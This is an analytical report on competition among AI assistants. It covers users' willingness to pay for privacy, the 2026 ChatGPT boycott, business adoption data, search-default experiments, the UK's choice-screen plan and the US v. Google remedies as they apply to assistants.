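Zou included an experiment on how much users value privacy. Each respondent made six choices between two invented subscription plans and could also turn both down. The plans varied at random in monthly price and in three other features: whether people review conversations, whether the developer trains its model on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content. Zou then estimated how strongly each feature, and each extra dollar, affected the choice between the two plans. The ratio of the two gives a value in dollars:

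*value of avoiding a feature = effect of the feature on choice ÷ effect of $1 on choice*

Respondents were 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan without human review, and each extra dollar made them about one point less likely to choose a plan. They would therefore pay about $11 a month to keep people from reading their conversations.

| Feature avoided | Value per month | Choices in which it was the main reason |
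|---|---|---|
| Human review | $11.20 | 29% |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |

Price was the main reason in another 38% of choices. Respondents valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks they considered harmless and $15.24 for the most sensitive ones. They valued avoiding training at $2.42 and $4.35, respectively. Their dislike of sponsored answers stayed about the same.

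Nobody in the experiment paid anything, and people often say they would pay more than they do. The ranking of the three features is therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts. Only 18% of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, although more than 80% said they were concerned about how developers use their conversations.

Lack of knowledge explains part of this gap. About 60% of users didn't know whether their assistant trained on their chats. Those who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats and memory controls, and knowing made more difference than being one point more concerned on a five-point scale. Users can't leave over a practice they don't know about, so a developer could weaken privacy and lose few of them even if switching were effortless.

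Sponsored answers are easier to notice. In the earlier example, Ruth would accept a loss of up to $3.33 a month before moving to an equally good rival. If she disliked sponsored answers as much as Zou's average respondent, she might switch to an ad-free rival of the same quality and price even if none of her context transferred. But the $10 a month value of her context is invented, and Zou's experiment can't provide a real figure because memory wasn't among the features. A future survey could use the same method to measure it by offering one plan that remembers the user and one that doesn't.

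### The ChatGPT boycott

A sudden wave of switching began at the end of February 2026. The Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude, and OpenAI took over a deal worth up to $200 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that users responded by boycotting ChatGPT.

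On Saturday 28 February, American users uninstalled the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the same day (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). Uninstalls stayed high for weeks and peaked between 9 and 15 March at about three times their average. Huang adds that many of the people who left appeared to move to Claude.

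Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT for only five days, from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT then regained the lead and still held it in June, though by a much smaller margin than before the boycott. Claude's share of American users rose from 4.4% in May 2025 to nearly 14% a year later. The boycott probably accounts for some of that rise, but Claude was also gaining users through its reputation for professional work.

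The boycott shows that people can leave an assistant within days if they object strongly enough to what its developer does. Tools for importing memories may have made leaving easier for some. But Sensor Tower published percentages rather than the number of people who left, and ChatGPT's app still reached a billion monthly users in May. Uninstalling the app doesn't delete the account, so some people may have come back.

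People who leave in protest may also accept a loss they wouldn't accept for a slightly better model. The American Bazaar (2026) cites Sensor Tower's finding that users have become more willing to switch, often because of particular events. It also reports that Claude is approaching ChatGPT's user retention rate. If Claude keeps its users that well, some of the switching in March was permanent.

### Workplaces buy several

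Shares have moved faster among businesses, where the employer usually chooses the assistant. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and invoices, records which developers its American customers pay each month. Its sample covers more than 85,000 businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

In January 2026, 19.5% of these businesses paid Anthropic, up from about 4% a year earlier, and 35.9% paid OpenAI (Ramp, *Anthropic's breakout month*). Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April. By October, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

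OpenAI lost its lead but had a larger share in October than in January, which suggests that many businesses added Anthropic and kept OpenAI. In January, 16% of businesses paid both, twice as many as a year before. Kharazian's October figures imply that at least 28.6% did, because the shares of Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4% but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI. Ramp had raised the possibility that businesses were only testing a second supplier and would later settle on one, but so far the share paying both has grown.

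Ramp found that about 4% of each developer's business customers cancel each month. At a constant rate, 39% would be gone after a year, though the true figure is probably lower because new customers tend to cancel more often than established ones. Businesses could be leaving OpenAI for Anthropic even though the two cancellation rates are similar. Ramp argues that OpenAI's rate would then be higher, but Anthropic could have been losing customers at the same rate for other reasons. The overlap between the two customer bases is better evidence of whether businesses are switching.

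Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) concludes that businesses face little lock-in, because replacing a model is far easier than replacing the software that holds their customer or staff records. It makes an exception for Google and Microsoft, which sell their assistants together with office software. Ramp's data undercount these bundles, because a business that gets Gemini as part of Google Workspace doesn't pay for it separately and so doesn't count as a Gemini customer. The Decoder points out that Ramp's index also shows only which businesses pay for an assistant, not how much their staff use it.

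The business figures don't show that Ruth could move as easily. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, and a coding assistant gets most of its context from the company's own code, which a rival can read just as well if given access. A personal assistant depends more on what it has stored about its user. Employees also can't always act on their preferences. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) mentions businesses that have set company-wide defaults to limit the use of expensive models. In Zou's survey, employers or schools provide 72% of the paid Copilot plans.

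### Lock-in or a better product?

Lock-in could explain ChatGPT's large share and the habit of using a single assistant, but both could also arise because most people prefer ChatGPT. Apptopia suggests a third explanation for single use: the assistants are so similar, and developers copy each other's improvements so quickly, that few people need a second one.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had started with another tool rated ChatGPT 2.82. The paper attributes the gap to habit and anchoring, in which the first product becomes the standard for judging later ones. But the ratings don't settle whether that explanation is right, because the survey asked only current users to rate ChatGPT and may have missed people who started with it, disliked it and stopped using it.

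The same survey asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About two-thirds said they would stay with ChatGPT, with about 44% keeping their plan and 22% moving to a cheaper one. The rest said they would switch to a competitor (20%) or stop using AI tools (14%). Those who would stay might be satisfied or might feel unable to leave. The sample is too small to compare users with long and short histories.

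Evidence of users moving between assistants is more useful than market shares. The boycott and Anthropic's rise among businesses show that a leading developer can't take its customers for granted. They don't show that users with a lot of context can leave without losing much, because those who left may have had the least to lose. Much of the evidence also comes from a time when assistants stored less about their users. *Beyond Benchmarks* found that long-term memory was the second most requested feature in late 2025.

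Zou asked why people stay with their primary assistant. Claude's users gave the highest ratings to how well it suited them, 4.0 out of 5, and the lowest to habit, 3.3. Gemini's users gave the lowest rating to the cost of switching, 2.9, yet they were the least likely to use different assistants for different tasks (38%, compared with 51% of Claude's users). They may underestimate what they would lose by switching, since people notice missing context only after they have moved. But if their answers are accurate, something other than switching costs keeps them with Gemini, perhaps that it is what Zou calls a "settled default".

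## How strong are defaults, and does the evidence from search apply to assistants?

Some people may use Gemini mainly because it was on their phone when they bought it. Microsoft includes Copilot in Windows, and every iPhone comes with Siri. If a default alone can keep users, Google, Microsoft and Apple have an advantage that doesn't depend on how much user context their assistants have. The best evidence comes from web search, where the rivals are free and anyone can change the default in a few steps.

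People may keep a default because changing it takes effort or because they never think about changing it. They may also underestimate the alternative because the default kept them from trying it. A choice screen, which makes users pick a product, deals with effort and inattention but doesn't correct mistaken beliefs.

### Paying people to leave Google

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues separated these causes with a field experiment. In spring 2024 they recruited American adults from Prolific, the panel that Zou later used, who searched in Chrome or Microsoft Edge on a desktop or laptop. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their choice of search engine from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The results cover the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension to the end. About 96%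 of them were Google users, whom the researchers randomly assigned to a control group or one of three treatments.

| Group | What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | Made 1% of their searches on Bing |
| Active choice | Asked them to choose a default and showed them how to set it | 1.2% moved to Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered money to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose | 58% moved for $10; 33% of those who moved then chose to stay |
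| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted; Bing's share of their searches was 66% after one week, 60% after two and 46% after two months |

The active-choice group had only 149 members, so 1.2% is about two people. The true rate could be several times higher and still be small.

Money had a much larger effect. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share of searches to 31%, $10 raised it to 64% and $25 to 74%. Many people barely mind which search engine they use, but some wouldn't switch from Google even for $25.

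After the two weeks, the researchers asked the switch-bonus group the same question they had asked the active-choice group, but by then many in the switch-bonus group had used Bing. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of that group's searches, even counting the people who had refused the money, compared with 2.5% in the active-choice group. Of those who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. The second answer suggests that people stayed partly out of habit, and not only because they had better information.

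For half of the $10 group, the extension also reversed the order of Bing's results on each page without telling them. These Google users rated the reversed links about as poorly as they had expected to rate Bing's before trying it. Yet the reversal lowered Bing's later share by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop was not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a loss of up to nine points.

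Nobody asked the default-change group to choose again. Bing's share of the whole group's searches settled at about 40%, compared with 22% in the switch-bonus group. Of the people who still used Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

### Why people stay

Allcott and colleagues used these differences to estimate a model of how people choose. An attentive user moves from the default to the alternative when:

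*alternative's perceived quality advantage + user's personal taste for it > switching cost*

All three are in dollars per two weeks, with the one-off cost of switching spread over the future. Some users never make this comparison, so:

*alternative's share = (1 − φ) × S(perceived quality advantage − switching cost)*

Here φ is the proportion of users who never reconsider the default. S is the proportion of the remaining users whose taste for the default is weak enough that they choose the alternative. The alternative's quality advantage is negative when people think the default is better.

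Each comparison between groups helps estimate one part of the model. The active-choice group had help changing the setting, but its members were not much more likely to switch than the control group, so the estimated switching cost is less than half a cent per two weeks. The gap between the default-change and switch-bonus groups measures inattention. The estimated share of inattentive users, φ, is 34%, with a plausible range from 20% to 41%. The other users are likely to reconsider their choice in any two-week period.

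Comparing the switch-bonus group with the active-choice group gives the effect of experience. Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use it for two weeks. Afterwards, she would need $2.99. The 21-cent drop changed many people's choices because so many were close to indifferent.

Inattention therefore explains less of Google's lead than the 34% suggests. Most of the inattentive people in Chrome prefer Google, or think they do, and would have picked it anyway. By contrast, when the researchers asked Bing users to choose, 14% moved to Google. Those who spent two weeks with Google were no more likely to stay with it, so they seem to have already known what it was like.

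### What would change the market?

Allcott and colleagues used these estimates to simulate the American desktop search market as a contest between Google and Bing. The last column of the table gives the change in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | $5.92 |
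| Correct beliefs only | 79.7% | $0.32 |
| Active choice in both browsers | 89.1% | $5.47 |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing as the default in both browsers | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | $0.06 |
| Google shares its click data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |

Without any of the frictions, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would still have three-quarters of the market, so most of its lead comes from people liking its product. Correcting beliefs alone would raise Bing's share by nine points and active choice alone wouldn't raise it at all, but the two together would raise it by 13. Many Google users stay both because they think Google is better and because they aren't paying attention, and either reason is enough to keep them there.

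A choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's market share by 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere, which is roughly what might happen if Google could no longer pay browser companies to be the default, would raise it by 39 points. But this would cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because people who strongly prefer Google and never check their settings would keep using Bing. That figure is based on capping anyone's preference for Google at $25 per two weeks. With a cap of $50, the loss would be $110 a year.

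The delayed choice screen avoids most of that loss. People use Bing for two weeks, find out what it is like and then choose a search engine. This lowers Google's share by 15 points and leaves users almost no worse off. In the simulation, each person does this once every six years, when they replace their computer.

Using Bing's logs, Allcott and colleagues estimate that sharing Google's click data with Bing would improve Bing's results only slightly, raising the rate at which users click on the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. People who don't use Bing wouldn't see the improvement. This part of the analysis requires stronger assumptions than the experiment, and the economists call it speculative.

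All the simulations leave out Google's response, which could include redesigning its pages or showing fewer advertisements. The experiment also covered only computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than the average American adult, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10. Only 65 participants used Bing, so the results for that group are imprecise.

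The researchers have ties to Google and Microsoft. Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and Leon Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research. Matthew Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. According to the researchers' summary in ProMarket, Microsoft supplied the Bing logs but had no right to review the paper. The researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting any data, which limits how much anyone's sympathies could have shaped the main results.

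### Choice screens in practice

Real choice screens have had mixed effects. In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) studied three places where authorities acted against Google's default position on Android. Google's market share fell by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area, but by more than ten in Russia and Turkey. Their earlier estimates, described in a VoxEU column, were under two points for Europe, seven for Russia and 12 for Turkey. The size of the effect therefore depends on the method, but it is smallest in Europe in both versions.

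Europe and Russia both used choice screens, and Decarolis and colleagues attribute the different results to the number of users covered, the local market and the design of each remedy. Russia also had a domestic search engine, Yandex, which gained share after the screen appeared. A choice screen can only help a rival that people are willing to pick, so Yandex's gain would fit the American experiment if Russians already knew Yandex and thought well of it.

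Other research supports this. In 2022, Omar Vásquez Duque ran a survey experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Some participants had to choose a search engine, while others started with a default. Allcott and colleagues describe the results as showing that having to choose changed market shares little and that misperceptions contributed substantially to Google's high share. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, concludes from the research as a whole that choice screens alone have failed to change the European market.

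*User Choice Conduct Requirement* (2026), a proposal from Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that a large majority of British users have picked Google on the Android choice screen in every month since April 2020. But the screen appears only when someone sets up a device, and in 2024 only about 40% of eligible devices showed it. The CMA also objects to judging a choice screen by how many people switch, because a user who considers the options and picks Google has still made a choice. The simulations partly support this view, since active choice everywhere would deliver 92% of the consumer gain from removing every friction, even though Google's share would rise slightly. But it wouldn't give users a stronger rival to switch to later.

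The design of a choice screen makes some difference. Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023) reports an experiment in which design affected the outcome, and warns that a screen works less well if the phone's maker puts its own browser first. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and would gain from effective screens. The search company DuckDuckGo says users selected it about 40% more often on Europe's newer screen than on the older Android one, in countries where it is about as well known as in Britain. That increase is from a low base.

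An experiment described in *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) may soon fill the gap in the evidence on phones. It has 15 conditions on computers and iPhones. In one, participants install a small program that automatically changes their phone's default search engine to DuckDuckGo. In another, they choose from a list that leaves Google out. The researchers also ask participants about search engine quality before and after, to see whether people think better of a search engine once they have used it. They have not yet reported any results.

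### Do the same causes apply to assistants?

Mistaken beliefs did the most to protect Google, and they should matter less for assistants. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, and nearly everyone knew of both ChatGPT and Gemini. By contrast, before the search experiment began, its Google users had made almost 98% of their searches on Google. Because there are well-known assistants to choose from, a choice screen might work more as it did for search in Russia than in the rest of Europe.

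ChatGPT, which already leads the market, could benefit most. Most Gemini users have probably tried ChatGPT and have some idea how good it is, as Bing users did with Google. Claude's position is more like Bing's, since only a third of Zou's respondents had used it in the past month. Beliefs about assistants also go out of date quickly. Someone who tried Claude in 2024 and disliked it is judging a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

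Inattention probably keeps people on a default assistant, as it does with search engines, only where the assistant works like a browser's address bar. People who type a query there use the browser's default search engine without thinking about it. In the experiment, only 6.6% of users made more than a tenth of their searches on another engine. People have to open ChatGPT's app or website, so its lead can't come from this kind of default. An assistant that answers when someone holds down a button on the phone, or that appears beside an open document, is much closer to the address bar.

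Such placement also matters more when users don't strongly prefer one product. Under the search model, small frictions then have a large effect on which one they choose. *Beyond Benchmarks* found that the leading assistants satisfied their users about equally. If many people see little difference between them, they are fairly likely to use the one that is already there.

Search differs most from assistants in its switching costs. Moving from Google to Bing cost almost nothing in the experiment, so the 21 cents that two weeks of experience added to Bing's value was enough to change many minds. It wouldn't have been enough for Ruth in the earlier example, whose $40 cost of changing assistants, spread over a year, is about $1.54 per two weeks, nearly 400 times the estimate for search. Ruth's figure is invented, but it shows how sensitive the experiment's main result is to a real switching cost.

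Ruth would also learn less from trying a new assistant than from trying a new search engine. Two weeks with Bing is enough to learn roughly how good it is, but after two weeks with a new assistant, Ruth would only know how good it is without her context. A short trial could therefore confirm the mistaken belief it is meant to correct, at least for users with long histories.

For new users, who have no stored context to lose, a default works in the other direction. Suppose Ruth's younger colleague buys a phone with Gemini on it and uses Gemini because it is there. By the time she thinks about alternatives, it may have enough context about her to be the best assistant for her. A survey would record a real preference, but one that began with the default. A delayed choice screen would have the same problem. A person loses almost nothing by going back to Google after two weeks with Bing, but an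 assistant used during a trial would keep the context it had gathered, so a longer trial would make the final choice less neutral.

Of the findings from search, the one that shared data barely matters applies least to assistants. It concerns how clicks pooled from millions of people affect results for new queries, which Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning. It doesn't cover how much an assistant improves for Ruth when it can read her email. A preinstalled assistant may have an advantage that a default search engine never had, because the company that controls the phone can also give its assistant access to messages, contacts and the screen. People would then have a reason other than inattention to keep using it.

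### Assistants that come with the device

Zou's survey allows a rough check on whether preinstalled assistants get this advantage. Dividing each assistant's share as primary assistant by its share of past-month users gives the proportion of its users who rely on it as their main assistant.

| Assistant | Used it in the past month | Primary assistant | Monthly users who rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
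| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |

Copilot has about as many users as Claude, but far fewer of them rely on it. Windows and Office put Copilot in front of a huge number of people, which seems to have led people to try it, but not many made it their first choice. Gemini does better, with almost as many users as ChatGPT, perhaps because it is on Android and in Google's other products. Still, only a third of Gemini's users use it for most of their tasks.

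Microsoft has had more success with the address bar. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, about 73% of Edge users searched with Bing, compared with about 1% of Chrome users. The sample had only about 66 Edge users, and some may have chosen Edge because they like Microsoft's products, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the default. Still, Microsoft's defaults seem to work much better when they capture a query automatically than when they put an icon on the screen.

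These comparisons are crude. Zou didn't ask people whether their assistant came with their device, and a Copilot user may have it because an employer chose it. Comparing Gemini's share on Android phones with its share on iPhones would be more informative, although people who buy Android phones may already like Google's services. A better test would copy the search experiment by paying some people with new phones to use a different assistant for two weeks, then seeing who goes back when the payments stop. If researchers repeated this with people who had used their old assistant for a year, the difference in how many went back would show how much of the default's effect came from context.

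Siri raises a separate problem because its users choose neither the default assistant nor the model behind it. Apple says the rebuilt Siri processes requests only on Apple's own devices and servers, so Google can license Gemini for it without building up a record of Siri's users. Apple controls the default and keeps the context. It could presumably also replace Gemini with another company's model without asking users to do anything, so Google's customer here is Apple, which can leave much more easily than an individual user could.

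### Britain's plan to put assistants on the screen

The British regulator is trying to apply the lesson of the search experiment. In January 2026 it proposed that Google's choice screen let people "test-drive" a search service, for example for two weeks, before they settle on it. The proposal cites Allcott and colleagues for the idea that people need to use a search engine to judge it. Users would see the screen again every year, which should reach some people who never reconsider a default.

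In September the CMA (2026) revised the plan so that assistants could appear on the screen if they meet technical, security and other criteria. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, reports that the screen would list up to 12 services on Android and in Chrome, and that a test-drive would last at least a week. The CMA made the change partly because Google had been making its own search engine more like an assistant. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer whom Rijo quotes, notes that users can now move more easily from an ordinary search into a conversation in Google's AI Mode. A search default can therefore lead people to an assistant they never chose.

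Several publishers' groups and a technology trade association objected to the January plan, arguing that rival assistants didn't belong on the choice screens because the CMA had left Gemini out of its case against Google. Two respondents doubted that assistants could handle a search for a particular website. OpenAI argued that Google's search already ran on AI. In the later round of responses, Google opposed including assistants and OpenAI supported it (EconoTimes, *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens*, 2026). DuckDuckGo feared that the method for allocating places would favour large AI apps. On 5 November the CMA was still considering the responses and expected to decide by the end of the year (Wraight, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*, 2026).

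DuckDuckGo has reason to worry because Google's existing Android choice screen lists the five most popular services first, and a familiar name has an advantage wherever it appears on a list. A week's trial is long enough for people to judge DuckDuckGo, and perhaps ChatGPT's web search, but not an assistant that needs months to learn about its user.

The plan would also cover only part of the phone. In the January version, a user's choice applied to Chrome and to the search box on an Android home screen, but not to Google's own search app or to Circle to Search, which lets people look up whatever is on the screen. Someone could pick ChatGPT for search and still have Gemini as the phone's assistant. Google's hold on search would then weaken, and OpenAI, already the leader among assistants, would receive her searches as well as her conversations. If OpenAI kept the searches, it would have more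 context about her than before.

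## What did the US remedies against Google change for AI assistants?

A US federal court has changed the contracts for preinstalling search engines and assistants on devices, whereas Britain's plan would change the screens where people choose a search engine. The US case, *United States v. Google*, began in October 2020, when the Justice Department and 11 states accused Google of illegally maintaining a monopoly in web search. The remedies also cover Gemini and make companies such as OpenAI eligible for some of Google's search data.

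### How Google kept its monopoly

After a trial in autumn 2023, Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American law against monopolisation. A company may legally have a monopoly, but it may not keep one by shutting out competitors. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, Google had monopolies in general web search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. Three kinds of contract helped to protect them:

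- Browser companies such as Apple and Mozilla made Google their default search engine.
- Android phone makers that wanted the Play Store also had to take Google Search and Chrome.
- Phone makers and mobile carriers received a share of Google's advertising revenue, and a larger share if Google was the only search engine they preinstalled.

Half of all American searches went through the defaults in these contracts. Another 20% went through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves. Google's market share grew from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and on phones it was almost 95%.

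In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) describes how the contracts reinforced one another. Defaults brought Google more searches, which gave it more data and advertising revenue. The data improved its results and advertisements. Google could also raise advertising prices without losing much business to competitors, and it used the profits to pay for the next round of defaults. Rivals received too few searches to improve at the same rate, so they had less reason to invest.

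Mehta found that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's power, but he didn't think they were the only cause. He credited Google's engineers with building the best search engine and accepted that Microsoft had missed the shift to mobile phones. The contracts' contribution made them illegal but didn't justify every remedy the government wanted.

### How assistants entered the case

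Before the trial, Judge Mehta ruled for Google on the parts of the federal claims that concerned its voice assistant, and no trial witness described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. But when the court met again in April 2025 to consider remedies, the first witness made generative AI central to the dispute.

Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because people were asking chatbots instead. He doubted that any established search company could compete with Google to be Safari's default, but he thought newer companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity had a chance.

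Google objected that assistants were outside the markets where it had a monopoly. Mehta applied a test from the Microsoft antitrust litigation, where a court had extended a remedy to server software that played no part in the original violation. Under this test, a remedy can cover a new product if it works similarly to the products the monopolist held back and has a reasonable chance of weakening the monopoly. Assistants qualified because they can answer the same broad range of questions as a search engine. Mehta also wanted to stop Google from promoting Gemini with the kinds of contracts it had used for Search.

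Google was far behind in assistants at the time. Mehta cites OpenAI's estimate that it had about 85% of the American market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. Google estimated in March 2025 that Gemini handled 140 million queries a day and ChatGPT 1.2 billion. The remedies treat OpenAI as the challenger it is in search, even though it leads the market for assistants. Help against Google could also strengthen OpenAI against Anthropic and smaller developers, unless they use the remedies equally well.

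### What the judge refused to order

Mehta issued his remedies decision on 2 September 2025. He accepted Google's proposed contract restrictions, tightened them and added some of the government's other requests.

| What the government and states wanted | What Mehta decided |
|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome, and possibly of Android later | Neither |
| An end to almost all search-related payments to distributors | Google may pay for placement, but not for exclusivity |
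| Search index, user and advertising data for rivals | Some index and user data, no advertising data |
| Search results and advertisements for rivals | Yes, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Choice screens on Google's products | No |
| A ban on using Android, YouTube or Gemini to favour Google's search and advertising products | No |
| Supervision for up to ten years | Six years; Google had proposed three |

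Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome partly because Google hadn't used the browser to impose any illegal restraint. American courts also require clearer evidence that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly before they break up a company. Google's success had many other causes, so the evidence about its contracts didn't meet that standard. He refused to include a possible sale of Android in the remedies for the same reasons.

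Mehta extended the remedies to new products because of generative AI, which also made the future of search harder to predict. The California Lawyers Association's *Antitrust and Consumer Protection* notes that he contrasted a search market "frozen" for more than ten years with a "highly competitive" one for generative AI. He wrote that courts should approach remedies with humility, since he had to predict how a technology outside his expertise would develop. That uncertainty is a reason to prefer orders that a court can easily adjust later, unlike the sale of a browser.

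He allowed payments for a more practical reason. He expected a ban to substantially harm the companies that receive the money, in some cases cripplingly, and to hurt consumers and related markets. He left open the possibility of a ban, however. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December, which explains the final terms, describes the ban as rejected "for now."

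### One-year contracts

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), also dated 5 December, turned the decision into binding rules. Most start 60 days later and run for six years, until February 2032. They apply to phones, tablets and computers sold in the United States, except those running Google's ChromeOS.

Suppose a phone maker wants Google as the search engine in its browser and ChatGPT as the assistant that opens when someone holds down the power button. Google can't withhold the Play Store, Maps or any other app to make the company take Gemini. It also can't make its payment for Search depend on what the power button does, though it can offer a separate payment to have the button open Gemini. The phone maker could choose differently for each phone, because the judgment counts two phones of the same model as separate devices.

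Similar rules cover Apple. Google can pay to be the default search engine in Safari, but it can't require Apple to also use Google in Siri or in Safari's private browsing mode. Google must also leave Apple free to promote other search engines and assistants.

Every contract under which Google pays for placement of Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini must end within a year. Google wanted longer contracts that partners could leave once a year without a fee. Judge Mehta refused because Google's partners had usually renewed without seriously considering anyone else, according to his December opinion. With a fixed end date, rivals know when to prepare a bid and partners have some leverage. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) notes that the limit gives AI companies in particular a chance to compete for important placements.

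Google also asked for looser rules for Gemini, so that it could license Maps and YouTube on the condition that a partner distribute only Google's AI products. It argued that Microsoft was already making similar deals for Copilot. Mehta found no evidence of such deals and saw no reason to allow Google to set terms for Gemini that it could no longer set for Search.

This part of the judgment probably helps rival assistants most. Before the case, a phone maker risked losing income from Google if it gave another company's product a good position. Perplexity got a deal with Motorola, but its app was not on the home screen and users couldn't open it by voice. Only weeks before the remedies hearing, Google told three Android partners that they could preinstall and promote other assistants.

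A rival still has to outbid Google each year, and Google can pay out of its search revenue. The rival also has to persuade people to use the product it has placed, which Microsoft has struggled to do with Copilot.

It isn't clear whether the one-year limit applies to Apple's deal with Google for the new Siri. The rules mainly concern payments Google makes to have its products distributed, whereas Apple reportedly pays Google to use a version of Gemini inside Siri. The judgment covers AI products that answer a wide variety of questions, but it doesn't specifically mention a model that another company runs under its own name.

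### Search data for AI companies

Google must also share some of its search data at marginal cost, which is what it costs Google to supply the extra data. To receive the data, a company must be a *qualified competitor*, which requires it to meet security standards, accept regular audits, show that it plans to compete in or with Google's search or search advertising markets, and pose no risk to national security. It must requalify every year. Mehta rewrote the definition to clearly include companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity.

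The first dataset comes from Google's index of the web. For each page, it includes the address, any duplicates, the dates when Google first saw and last visited the page, a spam score, and a marker for the type of device. The judgment doesn't require Google to share its ranking methods, so a rival would learn which pages exist and which are probably spam, but would still have to work out which page best answers a question.

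The second dataset comes from people's use of Google Search. Google must provide the user data behind two of its models, GLUE and RankEmbed, at least twice during the six years. The government, advised by a committee of experts, first decides how to protect users' privacy. Google then has up to six months to put those protections in place. Stronger protections may make the data less useful, and the judgment allows the court to consider this when deciding how many releases to require.

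Companies may use the data for a search engine, search advertising or an assistant, but they may not sell it or pass it on without permission. Allcott and colleagues expected shared click data to make little difference in search, but they didn't study assistants.

### Search results for assistants

Search results may help assistants more than the data does. A language model has no information about events after its training, and its output sometimes includes made-up facts. Developers reduce both problems by having the assistant search the web and base its answer on the results. An OpenAI executive testified that search is necessary for the company's plan to build a "super assistant" that can help with any task.

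Google must license its web results, along with some local information, maps, images and videos, to qualified competitors for five years, and deliver them immediately through a software connection. In the first year, a company can use Google's results for at most 40% of its American queries. The limit then falls, because Mehta wants rivals to build their own search systems and not depend on Google permanently.

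The licence covers only queries from human users in the United States and excludes "synthetic queries," a term the judgment doesn't define. This could seriously restrict assistants, though it would rarely affect an ordinary search engine. If Ruth asks for a hotel near a trade fair, her assistant might run ten searches to compare locations and prices, although she typed only one request. On a strict reading, Google wouldn't have to answer any search the assistant wrote, but a looser reading would require it to answer all ten because they serve a person's request.

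The terms protect user context. A rival decides how much to tell Google about the person searching, apart from what Google needs to run the service, prevent abuse and obey the law. Google can keep and use the queries only as far as the strictest of its existing contracts for supplying search results allows. If OpenAI bought results under this licence, Google would therefore learn little about ChatGPT's users. The protection is weaker for the search ads that Google must also supply, because Google may use data from them to improve its advertising systems.

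### Who checks that Google complies?

The judgment provides for a technical committee of five experts in fields such as software, economics and privacy. The Justice Department, Google and a group of states led by Colorado each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. Google pays the committee's costs.

The committee can interview Google's staff, inspect its documents and study its source code. It reports to the government every three months for the first three years and every six months after that. Anyone can send it a complaint, but only the government and the states can enforce the judgment in court. The committee's findings are confidential, and its members can't speak publicly about its work. Rivals and researchers may therefore have trouble telling whether a remedy failed because Google didn't comply or because the remedy itself was weak.

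Google and the government already disagree about what compliance requires. Google has complained to the court that federal and state enforcers are demanding unreasonable measures that go beyond Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Can rivals compete while Google keeps paying?

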